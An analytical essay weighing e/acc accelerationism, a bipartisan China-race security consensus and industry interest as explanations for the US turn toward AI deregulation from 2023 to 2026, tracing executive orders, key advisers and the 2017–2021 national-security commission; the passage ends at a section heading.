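# China-race arguments and accelerationism as explanations for US AI deregulation

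## What changed in US AI policy and how to test an explanation of it

From October 2023 until January 2025, the US government was building a system to oversee the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden had ordered the largest developers to report on their work, and federal agencies were writing guidelines for safety testing. President Donald Trump ended this effort on the first day of his second term. Since then, the declared goal of US policy has been AI dominance, meaning clear global superiority in AI technology and markets. The administration has also set out to block state AI laws. The term "deregulatory turn" refers to this shift away from binding or planned rules.

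Observers disagree about what caused the deregulation. Some credit effective accelerationism (e/acc) and the investors who took up its themes. E/acc is an online movement, begun in 2022, whose members want AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Others credit Washington's worry about China, which predates the movement. Skeptics of both accounts suspect that AI companies talked about China to get the light rules they wanted anyway. The cause affects what could reverse the policy. If officials dropped the rules for the sake of national security, evidence that an AI system endangers national security might lead them to restore some. If they did it to please the industry, a change of mind in the industry would matter more. Such evidence and such a change of mind both came in 2026, which makes that year unusually useful for testing the explanations.

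### The federal acts

Almost all of the turn took place through executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as easily. Congress had still not attempted a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The main acts are these:

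- 30 October 2023. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Developers of the largest models now had to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government.
- 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions that he cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
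- 23 January 2025. Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, and made "global AI dominance" federal policy. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to undo whatever agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way.
- 23 July 2025. The administration published its strategy, the AI Action Plan, under the title "Winning the Race". The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, groups the measures under innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad.
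- 11 December 2025. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened part of their federal broadband money.
- 2 June 2026. Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers may let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order came after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, as described in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

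Trump has continued this approach since. On 29 September 2026 he told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and technology executives signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

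The policy change was smaller than the word "deregulation" suggests. Biden's order required some companies to report to the government, but they could train and release models without anyone's approval. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department settled on its own definition, the duty applied to developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to owners of any data center able to perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. At full capacity, such a data center would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for models. Developers of models above that threshold had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

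That duty was part of a much larger program. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Many of these were guidelines and studies, though Biden also told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines compulsory in critical infrastructure. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported that tech groups threatened to challenge the order. Trump's officials objected mostly to what might follow it. In the Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), they complained of a regime that the order "foreshadowed". Trump's repeal therefore removed both a reporting duty and the prospect of rules, and an explanation has to account for why that prospect bothered people so much.

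The government also tightened its control over AI in some ways. The Action Plan includes stricter enforcement of export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad (here, mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them). It also tells agencies to buy only from developers whose systems are free of "ideological bias". In *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler (2025) found that provision remarkably heavy-handed for a document largely about removing regulations. In June 2026, the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that someone could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because the US has no AI-specific safety law.

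Trump also sought to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding or blocking them through federal action. He could not do this just by signing an order, so he told officials to sue, draft a bill for Congress and attach conditions to grants. Congress had by then failed more than once to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Such attempts drew criticism from both parties and pushback from some governors, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The Republican opposition is hard to explain if the whole turn in AI policy was ordinary Republican policy.

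### The camps and the four explanations

An accelerationist is anyone who opposes slowing or restricting AI development as a matter of principle, whether or not they use the label e/acc. A China hawk gives priority to limiting China's power and judges AI policy by that aim. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which are called frontier models. Some labs are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

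People do not fit neatly into these groups. In December 2024 Trump chose David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Jacob Helberg of the software company Palantir for a senior economic post at the State Department. Helberg talks like a hawk and has described a "Grey War" with China, Russia, Iran and other states. Sacks is easier to place among the accelerationists, and in 2026 he reacted with hostility when lab leaders called for a slowdown. Yet the online law and policy journal Just Security noted before the inauguration that both men had long pushed for more AI in the military. Industry leaders are divided too. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was among those who backed the slowdown, while Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

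Nearly anyone in these groups can use the race argument, the claim that because the US competes with China in AI, it should avoid rules that slow American developers. The four explanations differ over who believed the argument and whether it influenced anyone.

According to the accelerationist explanation, the people who shaped the policy thought restraint was wrong in itself, a view they took from e/acc or from investors with similar opinions. They would have wanted the rules gone even if China had no AI industry.

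The security explanation attributes deregulation to the national-security consensus, the view shared by both US parties since about 2017 that leading China in AI is a vital national interest. According to this explanation, officials who held that view concluded that rules would make the country lose its lead. Accelerationists also wanted fewer rules, but on this account they got more credit for deregulation than they deserved.

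The industry explanation is that companies and investors wanted light rules for commercial reasons, such as lower costs and less legal exposure, and talked about China because doing so persuades policymakers in Washington.

According to the merger explanation, hawks and accelerationists had adopted so many of each other's ideas by 2025 that it makes little sense to ask which camp won. On this account, hawks had come to treat fast AI development as a security policy, and accelerationists had taken up beating China as a reason to build fast.

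More than one of these four explanations can be right. If a lobbyist cynically makes a security argument and an official comes to believe it sincerely, the industry explanation accounts for the lobbyist's motive and the security explanation for the official's. Specifying whose motive is being explained resolves much of the disagreement between the two.

### Why a stated reason proves little

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and speaking of keeping the lead over China. Politicians choose public reasons for their effect on an audience, and a reason can be effective whether or not it is the real one, so his statement alone doesn't show that competition with China was his actual motive.

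The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this weakens the evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the statement if China was the motive ÷ chance of the statement if it was not)

In an invented example, a president motivated by China mentions China 90 percent of the time, and a president with another motive mentions it 75 percent of the time because the argument is popular. The ratio is 1.2, so a listener who started at even odds and then heard the president mention China should be only about 55 percent confident that China was the motive. If a private message then turns up of a kind that a president motivated by China would write 60 percent of the time and any other president 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 6, and the listener's confidence should rise to about 88 percent.

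Another weakness of official documents is that they list many reasons together. In the December 2025 order, the White House cited a race with adversaries, the burden that 50 sets of rules would put on start-ups, ideological bias in state laws, and the reach of some laws beyond state borders. Such a list doesn't show which reason would have been enough alone. Omissions are also hard to interpret. The preamble to the January 2025 revocation discusses diversity programs, borders and climate policy but not AI or China, perhaps only because the same preamble covered 78 repeals.

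Even when a stated reason did not motivate a policy, it can constrain the officials who gave it. Officials who have defended a policy on security grounds will find it harder to dismiss a security problem later.

### Four tests

Because a cause must come before its effect, timing can rule out explanations but cannot confirm them, and it works best on single acts. Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, so nothing that happened after the election can explain the promise, though it might well explain something in the Action Plan. Timing does little to decide between the accelerationist and security explanations, since the accelerationist movement (e/acc) began in 2022 and the security consensus dates from about 2017, both early enough to have had an influence. Comparison with Trump's first term is more useful. He signed an order on "Maintaining American Leadership" in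 AI in 2019, three years before e/acc began, so the theme of leadership cannot have come from the movement. But Just Security points out that his orders of 2019 and 2020 also stressed safe, responsible and transparent AI. Rivalry with China was already a concern in the first term, so it does not obviously explain what changed between the two terms. Accelerationism might explain the change, as might the fact that by 2025 there was a Biden program to repeal.

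Another check is whether people give the same reasons in private as in public. Evidence could come from leaked messages, court records, lobbying papers and what executives tell their investors. A company that warned Congress about China while quietly lobbying to sell China its best chips would do badly on this check. Such evidence is scarce, though, and leaks are rarely a fair sample. It also shows only whether people are sincere, and an insincere argument can still change policy.

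The best evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different choices. Accelerationists, hawks who accept the race argument and companies that disliked the reporting duty could all welcome the end of Biden's order, so the repeal is almost no evidence of which of them mattered. Chip exports are a better test because a hawk wants to keep the best chips from China, an accelerationist has reason to dislike limits on the trade, and a chip designer loses sales. Government review of frontier models also divides people, since a hawk may want the security agencies to see a dangerous model first, while an accelerationist sees the beginnings of a license. If the camps had merged, such disputes should be few or mild. A pattern over several disputes is more reliable than one result. Trump had postponed a similar policy less than two weeks before he signed the June 2026 order, as O'Brien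 (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, so anyone who had decided in May which camp had won would have had to reconsider in June.

Another test is whether the change would probably have happened without the proposed cause. This can be judged only by comparison, for instance with Trump's first term or with his treatment of Biden's orders in other fields. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on the same afternoon as Biden's orders on ethics pledges, Arctic drilling and climate, among 78 repeals, so he hardly needed a theory of AI to cancel it. Partisan habit explains the Action Plan and the campaign against state laws less well, because they took months of work and met resistance.

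A cause that fails this last test may still be real. If two factions in a legislature each have enough votes to sink a bill and both vote against it, the bill would still fail if either faction were removed, but it would be odd to conclude that neither defeated it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it may have happened wherever accelerationists, hawks and companies all wanted the same thing. It is also possible for one cause to decide whether a policy changes and another to decide what replaces it. The race argument could have contributed almost nothing to the repeal of Biden's order and a great deal to the Action Plan. Any explanation must also allow for a general Republican dislike of regulation, donations such as the $1 million that Meta, Amazon and Altman each reportedly gave to Trump's inaugural fund, and the quarrel over "woke AI", the complaint that developers build left-wing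 bias into their systems.

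## The view that accelerationists won the argument

People who credit the accelerationists point to particular people. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who embraced e/acc in 2023, backed Trump in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner in Andreessen's firm, then became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and helped write the December 2025 order against state AI laws. On this view, Republicans already disliked regulation but had no settled opinion about AI until the accelerationists convinced them that slowing AI does harm in itself and that people who want to slow it are political opponents.

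### What the founders believed

The movement started on Twitter in May 2022, when a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, he and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, wrote down the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which called it a "physics-first view". Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum AI at Google and had since co-founded a chip start-up, Extropic.

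The founders' argument begins with the origin of life. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they hold that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse more of that energy. Living things are good at this, which is supposed to explain why they reproduce. Intelligence speeds up the process by letting organisms spot patterns and find new resources. The founders see companies and states as larger organisms of the same sort, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to those that can use them. More intelligence therefore furthers what the universe already does, and they want people to follow this "will of the universe" by accelerating it.

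The physics is real but supports less than they draw from it. They rely on a result related to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance of a microscopic process with the chance of the same process running backward:

chance forward ÷ chance backward = e^(entropy produced)

Entropy measures how far energy has spread out. A process that produces 10 units of entropy, in multiples of Boltzmann's constant, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it does not show that a civilization that uses a lot of energy is more likely than one that uses little. A likely future could also still be a bad one. A reader of the *Notes* made this objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things.

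The founders' politics depend less on thermodynamics. They argue that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and work from models too simple to predict it. They also argue that rules reduce variety, and draw on the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, in which average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, so selection cannot improve a population whose members are all equally fit. They conclude that a free market should discover what a new technology is good for. This is a decent argument where mistakes are small and correctable, but it is much weaker against a mistake that destroys the whole population, which is what many critics of fast AI development fear.

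Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. They told readers not to worry that the machines might lack consciousness, claiming, without giving evidence, that unconscious intelligences would lose out in evolution.

Their opponents were "AGI alarmists" and some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many in that movement think advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Accelerationists later settled on the shorter names "doomer", for someone who expects such a catastrophe, and "decel", for someone who wants to slow technology down. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, presents e/acc as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements" and hopes it will bring a renaissance in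 the West.

### From the manifesto to the Trump campaign

Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the movement money and a supporter whom people in Washington knew. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his AI order, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he wrote "We believe in accelerationism" (Andreessen, 2023). He put Beff Jezos and bayeslord first on its list of "patron saints". He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed at all, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he saw as a long campaign to demoralize society. That November, during the crisis over the OpenAI board's firing of Altman, he posted "E/acc!" (Fortune, 2023). By early December, Biden's commerce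 secretary, Gina Raimondo, had heard of accelerationism and called it too dangerous for AI.

Andreessen changed the doctrine as he passed it on. The founders expected machines to succeed humans, but he wrote that "All the machines work for us." He also gave countries a larger role. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treats states as one kind of organism among several and ends with enthusiasm for "network states", new communities that would compete for members. Andreessen wrote that America and its allies should be strong and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. He did not name China in the manifesto, though he had made China central to an essay on AI that June.

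In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups, or "Little Tech". They complained that regulators were being allowed to use investigations and threats against AI companies, as they had against blockchain. They argued that large companies welcome regulation because it shuts out smaller rivals. They also wanted the whole government to help US technology companies abroad against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". The agenda does not mention thermodynamics, machine successors or acceleration.

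Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Trump Vs. Biden*, compared the candidates on technology and endorsed Trump. A commentator at Broadband Breakfast argued that the agenda was a better guide to how Trump would govern than anything he or his campaign had said. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, wrote that their firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since announcing in December 2023 that it would support "techno-optimist" candidates, and that most of it went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main fund. That spending suggests that AI was not the firm's first concern in the election, but it doesn't show that Andreessen's accelerationism was insincere. He was still interested in the theory after Trump took office. In August 2025 his firm posted *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen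 and Ellis, 2025), a podcast on e/acc's roots in thermodynamics.

### Sacks, Krishnan and Vance

David Sacks reached the White House through Republican politics rather than through e/acc. After the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, he said Trump had disqualified himself from national office. By 2024 he was raising money for Trump, speaking at the Republican convention and lobbying for Vance as the running mate, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest*. When Trump appeared on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, Sacks complained about how hard it was to do business under Biden.

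In office, Sacks used the movement's term for its opponents, "doomers". He blamed public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, summed up as an alleged $1 billion plot to brainwash people. On machine successors, however, he was closer to the doomers than to Verdon, who would regard them as progress. Before his appointment, Sacks had called AGI "a potential successor species" and found it unsettling that OpenAI openly aimed to build it.

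Krishnan had a closer connection to e/acc. He joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2021, led its new London office in 2023 and left in November 2024, and Sacks then recruited him for the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' ties to industry. In January 2024 a leading e/acc figure complained that the World Economic Forum in Davos had invited effective altruists and "decels" but nobody from e/acc. Krishnan replied that he would be there and "Will plant the e/acc flag!" A user quoted the exchange on Manifold's *Will an effective accelerationist (e/acc) be in an important AI policy role*, a prediction market on whether a self-described e/acc would get an important White House job in AI. The market resolved to "yes" in November 2025. Krishnan's reply is weak evidence that he held e/acc beliefs, but it suggests he was happy to be associated with the label.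 He also influenced policy. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* credits him with an instrumental part in the order on state AI laws.

Vance gave the best-known statement of the administration's view at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because those rules may benefit the company more than the public. Andreessen and Horowitz had made the same argument seven months earlier, but Vance, a former venture capitalist, didn't need to learn it from them. He also promised that AI would be good for workers and free of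 ideological bias, and the second promise came from the quarrel over "woke AI".

If these advisers held the policy in place, it might have shifted when they left, and at first sight it did. Reuters reported that Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026. Trump signed the order on voluntary model reviews on 2 June, and four days later Krishnan said he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

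But the sequence is weak evidence. The alarm over Mythos is enough to explain the order. Krishnan had himself helped broker early-access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, and he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. Sacks also stayed involved. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose other members include Andreessen, Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, as The Daily Signal reported, and he took part in the dispute over the version of the review order that Trump dropped in May. Neither man still held his White House post when Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, so the policy could survive their departures, whoever first persuaded Trump of it.

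### Which beliefs reached policy

The table compares passages from the accelerationists' texts with what the administration did.

| What they wrote | What the administration did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz: regulators are starting to use investigations and threats against AI companies | The Action Plan orders a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations from the Biden years that might burden AI | Close |
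| Andreessen and Horowitz: the whole government should help US technology companies succeed abroad | The Action Plan promotes exports of complete American packages of chips, models and applications | Close |
| Andreessen: nuclear fission and fusion can supply nearly unlimited energy | The Action Plan backs both as power for AI | Close, though Republicans have long liked nuclear power |
| Jezos and bayeslord: progress depends on variety and freedom to experiment | The Action Plan encourages open models, which anyone can download and modify | Loose, since the founders' notes do not discuss open models |
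| Andreessen and Horowitz: the US should admit more skilled immigrants | Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in September 2025 | Opposite |
| Jezos and bayeslord: intelligence should move beyond biology | Nothing | None |

The close matches all involve Andreessen, and most involve the 2024 agenda, which contains the least e/acc. An official could have carried out the entire agenda without knowing that the movement existed.

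The accelerationists' allies opposed them on immigration. Trump had promised on *All-In* in June 2024 to give green cards to foreign graduates of American colleges. When he named Krishnan that December, nationalist supporters attacked Krishnan for supporting immigration, some in plainly racist terms (Axios, *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage*, 2024). Krishnan kept the job, but the nationalists later got much of what they wanted on visas. Andreessen's circle had access to Trump throughout, so access alone did not decide visa policy.

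The founders' faith in competition had a parallel in the White House. In August 2025 Sacks argued that several companies with strong frontier models were keeping one another in check, which prevented an "Orwellian" future in which a single model or faction ruled everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also enthusiastic about open-source AI. Verdon similarly imagines a future in which many intelligences compete and none takes over. But Sacks added that the rivalry "helps America win the AI race", and national victory is not part of the founders' vision.

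Krishnan moved further from that scheme. At an event in September 2025, he defined the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Whose chips the world uses should hardly matter to someone who sees states as temporary containers for intelligence. A less strict accelerationist could still agree with him, reasoning that American companies will build faster if they have more customers.

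Krishnan also rejected the idea that AGI was close. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This matters for the accelerationist explanation because Verdon opposes restrictions for a different reason. Verdon expects machines to surpass humans and wants it to happen, while an official who thinks AGI is far off can oppose the same restrictions because he sees nothing yet to restrict. Krishnan had once offered to plant the e/acc flag, but in office he defended its conclusion with a premise that its founders would reject. That premise soon looked weaker, since Mythos alarmed his own administration within a year. Trump's order of September 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence" brought the language of surpassing humans into government, but only after Krishnan had left, and it changed a name without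 making machine successors a national goal.

### Influence or ordinary free-market belief

Much of what did reach policy is older than e/acc. The founders' case against regulators resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners cannot gather knowledge scattered among millions of people. Andreessen cites that argument by name. Republicans had been making it for decades, and Trump's first administration had already applied it to AI. In November 2020 his budget office told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. That was eighteen months before Verdon's first post about e/acc and almost three years before Andreessen called the Precautionary Principle an enemy.

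Two other matches are also weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, and he linked the promise to censorship rather than to technological progress. Accelerationists were also not alone in defending open models, since in July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting them.

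Hostility to safety advocates is harder to explain without the accelerationists. Trump had endorsed safe AI in his first-term orders, and even when the budget office warned against too much precaution, it did not treat safety researchers as enemies. By 2025 Vance was mocking safety concerns in front of foreign governments, Sacks was attacking doomers, and the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Accelerationists had spent the previous two years attacking the same people in much the same language, and some of them knew the officials personally. But there is also a competing, partisan explanation. Two of effective altruism's biggest funders, Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, were prominent Democratic donors, which gave Republicans a reason to distrust AI safety whatever they thought about technology.

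Accelerationists can fairly reply that a general belief in markets does not settle what to do about AI. Many free-market economists accept rules against harms to bystanders, such as pollution, and an AI disaster would be such a harm. In 2023 the question was open even among Republicans. Altman asked the Senate that May to require licenses for the most powerful models, and in September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and a Democratic colleague proposed a licensing system. Someone had to persuade people who believed in markets that AI was no exception, and persuasion often works by showing people that a new case falls under something they already believe. Andreessen tried to persuade them by arguing that delay kills people too, and he openly acknowledged his debt to older thinkers. His patron saints include Hayek and Milton Friedman as well as Beff Jezos.

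This reply answers the charge that e/acc was only free-market belief under a new name, but it doesn't show that accelerationists persuaded anyone. Evidence of that would be an official who leaned toward rules for AI and changed his mind after talking to an accelerationist, or a draft order with accelerationists' edits. The officials who are easiest to trace are poor examples. Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm and already agreed with accelerationists. Sacks changed his mind about Trump, and he said his complaint was about doing business under Biden. Vance had distrusted large technology companies for years. An administration of ordinary free-market Republicans would probably have produced most of the table's close matches too, so by the odds formula those matches should raise confidence in e/acc's influence only slightly. The contempt for safety advocates deserves more weight, because Trump's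 first administration had the same free-market beliefs and did not express that contempt.

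## The view that an older national-security consensus prevailed

In July 2017, almost five years before Verdon's first post about e/acc, China's government released a plan to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. People who favor the security explanation point to the alarm this caused in Washington. They argue that by 2021 officials of both parties had agreed that the US should stay ahead of China, and that the first Trump administration had already told agencies to regulate AI lightly to keep the US in the lead. If they are right, the second Trump administration returned to an existing policy, and the accelerationists who joined it had little left to persuade it of.

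### From China's plan to the 2020 memo

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the plan in English, in *Full Translation*, twelve days after its release. The State Council, China's cabinet, wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to lead the world in some technologies by 2025. Its target for the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan a year by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030. The planners called AI "a new focus of international competition" and admitted that China lagged in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. They also intended to regulate AI while competing, and wanted the first AI laws and the ability to assess the safety of AI systems by 2025.

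The best-known American reaction came from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board. Schmidt (2017), in *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, told a Washington audience that China would catch up by 2020, surpass the US by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. This forecast went further than the plan, whose 2025 target covered only some technologies. Later in the same session, he guessed that the two countries might be level in five years. He also asked, "Weren't we the ones in charge of AI dominance here in our country?", using the phrase "AI dominance" more than seven years before Trump made it federal policy.

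The talk reminded Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promising to bury the West, as Clark (2017) reported in *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*. Schmidt disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong to define AI as a weapon, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). His remedies were a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for gifted computer scientists, including Iranians, and did not include lighter regulation. He also criticized Trump's proposed cuts to research.

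In *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in February 2019, Trump called American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. He told agencies to reduce barriers to the use of AI and to keep American technology out of the hands of "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", without naming any. He gave his national security adviser 120 days to prepare a separate plan, which could be secret, for protecting the US advantage, and gave the budget office 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI.

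The guidance took 21 months and was issued as Vought (2020), *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. Russell Vought, then Trump's budget director, told agencies not to "needlessly hamper" AI. He returned to the job in 2025, so the memo is a better guide to the second term than most documents of its age. He told agencies to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace. An agency would therefore judge a driverless car against human drivers rather than perfect safety. He suggested waivers and pilot programs as alternatives to rules. He also pointed out that agencies could sometimes use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws", five years before Trump's order against such laws.

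Most important for the security explanation, Vought warned in an official instruction to every agency that too much precaution "could undermine America's position as the global leader" in AI. This is the race argument without China's name. *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, already described the policy in the terms used in 2025.

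The memo still differs from the deregulatory turn. Vought limited it to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, so it did not cover anything like AGI. He accepted narrowly tailored rules where the evidence supported them, and he asked agencies to promote safety and consider disclosure. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from that December, found the memo reasoned and nuanced but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation. There was little time for that effect to appear, because Vought signed the memo two weeks after Trump lost the election and agencies' compliance plans were not due until May 2021, when Biden was president. The memo also fits ordinary Republican free-market belief about as well as it fits the security explanation.

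People outside the White House also made the argument. Vanian (2020) reported in Fortune that in September 2020 the Republican congressman Will Hurd said breaking up great American companies was not how the US would "out-compete China", and that Schmidt agreed. Schmidt's interests as a technology executive may have shaped his opinion, which is a question for the industry explanation. Hurd's remark is enough for the security explanation because he was a politician with a national-security background.

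### The commission and its alumni

Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair. Its 15 members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business. They approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The commission's *Final Report* said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China could overtake the US in AI within a decade.

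The commissioners' main remedy was more federal spending. They wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. They wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and proposed agreeing with allies to limit exports of chipmaking equipment. They also asked for a technology council led by the vice president, a federal academy to train digital specialists, and easier immigration for people with AI skills. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, put the first installment at $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions. They dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy". In the strategy chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners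 denied wanting a state-directed economy but called for a stronger government role. They also proposed regular high-level talks with China about technology.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence saw testing as a way to compete. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that if systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) noted that the commission recommended risk and impact assessments, technical standards and third-party testing. Most of these measures would have bound the FBI, the intelligence agencies and other government users of AI rather than private developers. Few frontier models existed in 2021, so the commission could hardly have settled how to regulate frontier labs.

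Schmidt continued the work through a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which did take up regulation. In *An American Approach to AI Governance* (2022), SCSP's staff opposed a single AI regulator and thought the European Union's planned AI law might stifle innovation. They preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields and to concentrate on uses that could do major harm. But they warned against the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things", because a disaster could produce a backlash and much heavier rules. In *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), they blamed "market fundamentalism" for sending critical manufacturing abroad. They modeled *Vision for Competitiveness* (2023) on NSC-68, the 1950 paper that urged a military buildup and a global strategy to contain the Soviet Union. The Center for a New American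 Security (CNAS), where Schmidt had spoken in 2017, wanted a somewhat smaller role for the state. CNAS (2021) called for a "recalibration of government involvement" in technology but did not want officials to pick winners.

Some of the people behind these ideas later carried them out. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford before founding Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He sat on the Commission, worked in Biden's White House and then took over RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House as technology advisers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race story, cites Wired reporting that traces the 2022 chip controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

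These careers show how a think tank's proposal could become federal policy. They also make it harder to argue that the same hawks simply carried on under Trump. CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation backed by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the effective altruism donors whom Republicans distrusted. So the security establishment of the Biden years included some of the people whom accelerationists called doomers, and those people were also worried about China.

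### Chips, AGI and the last Biden year

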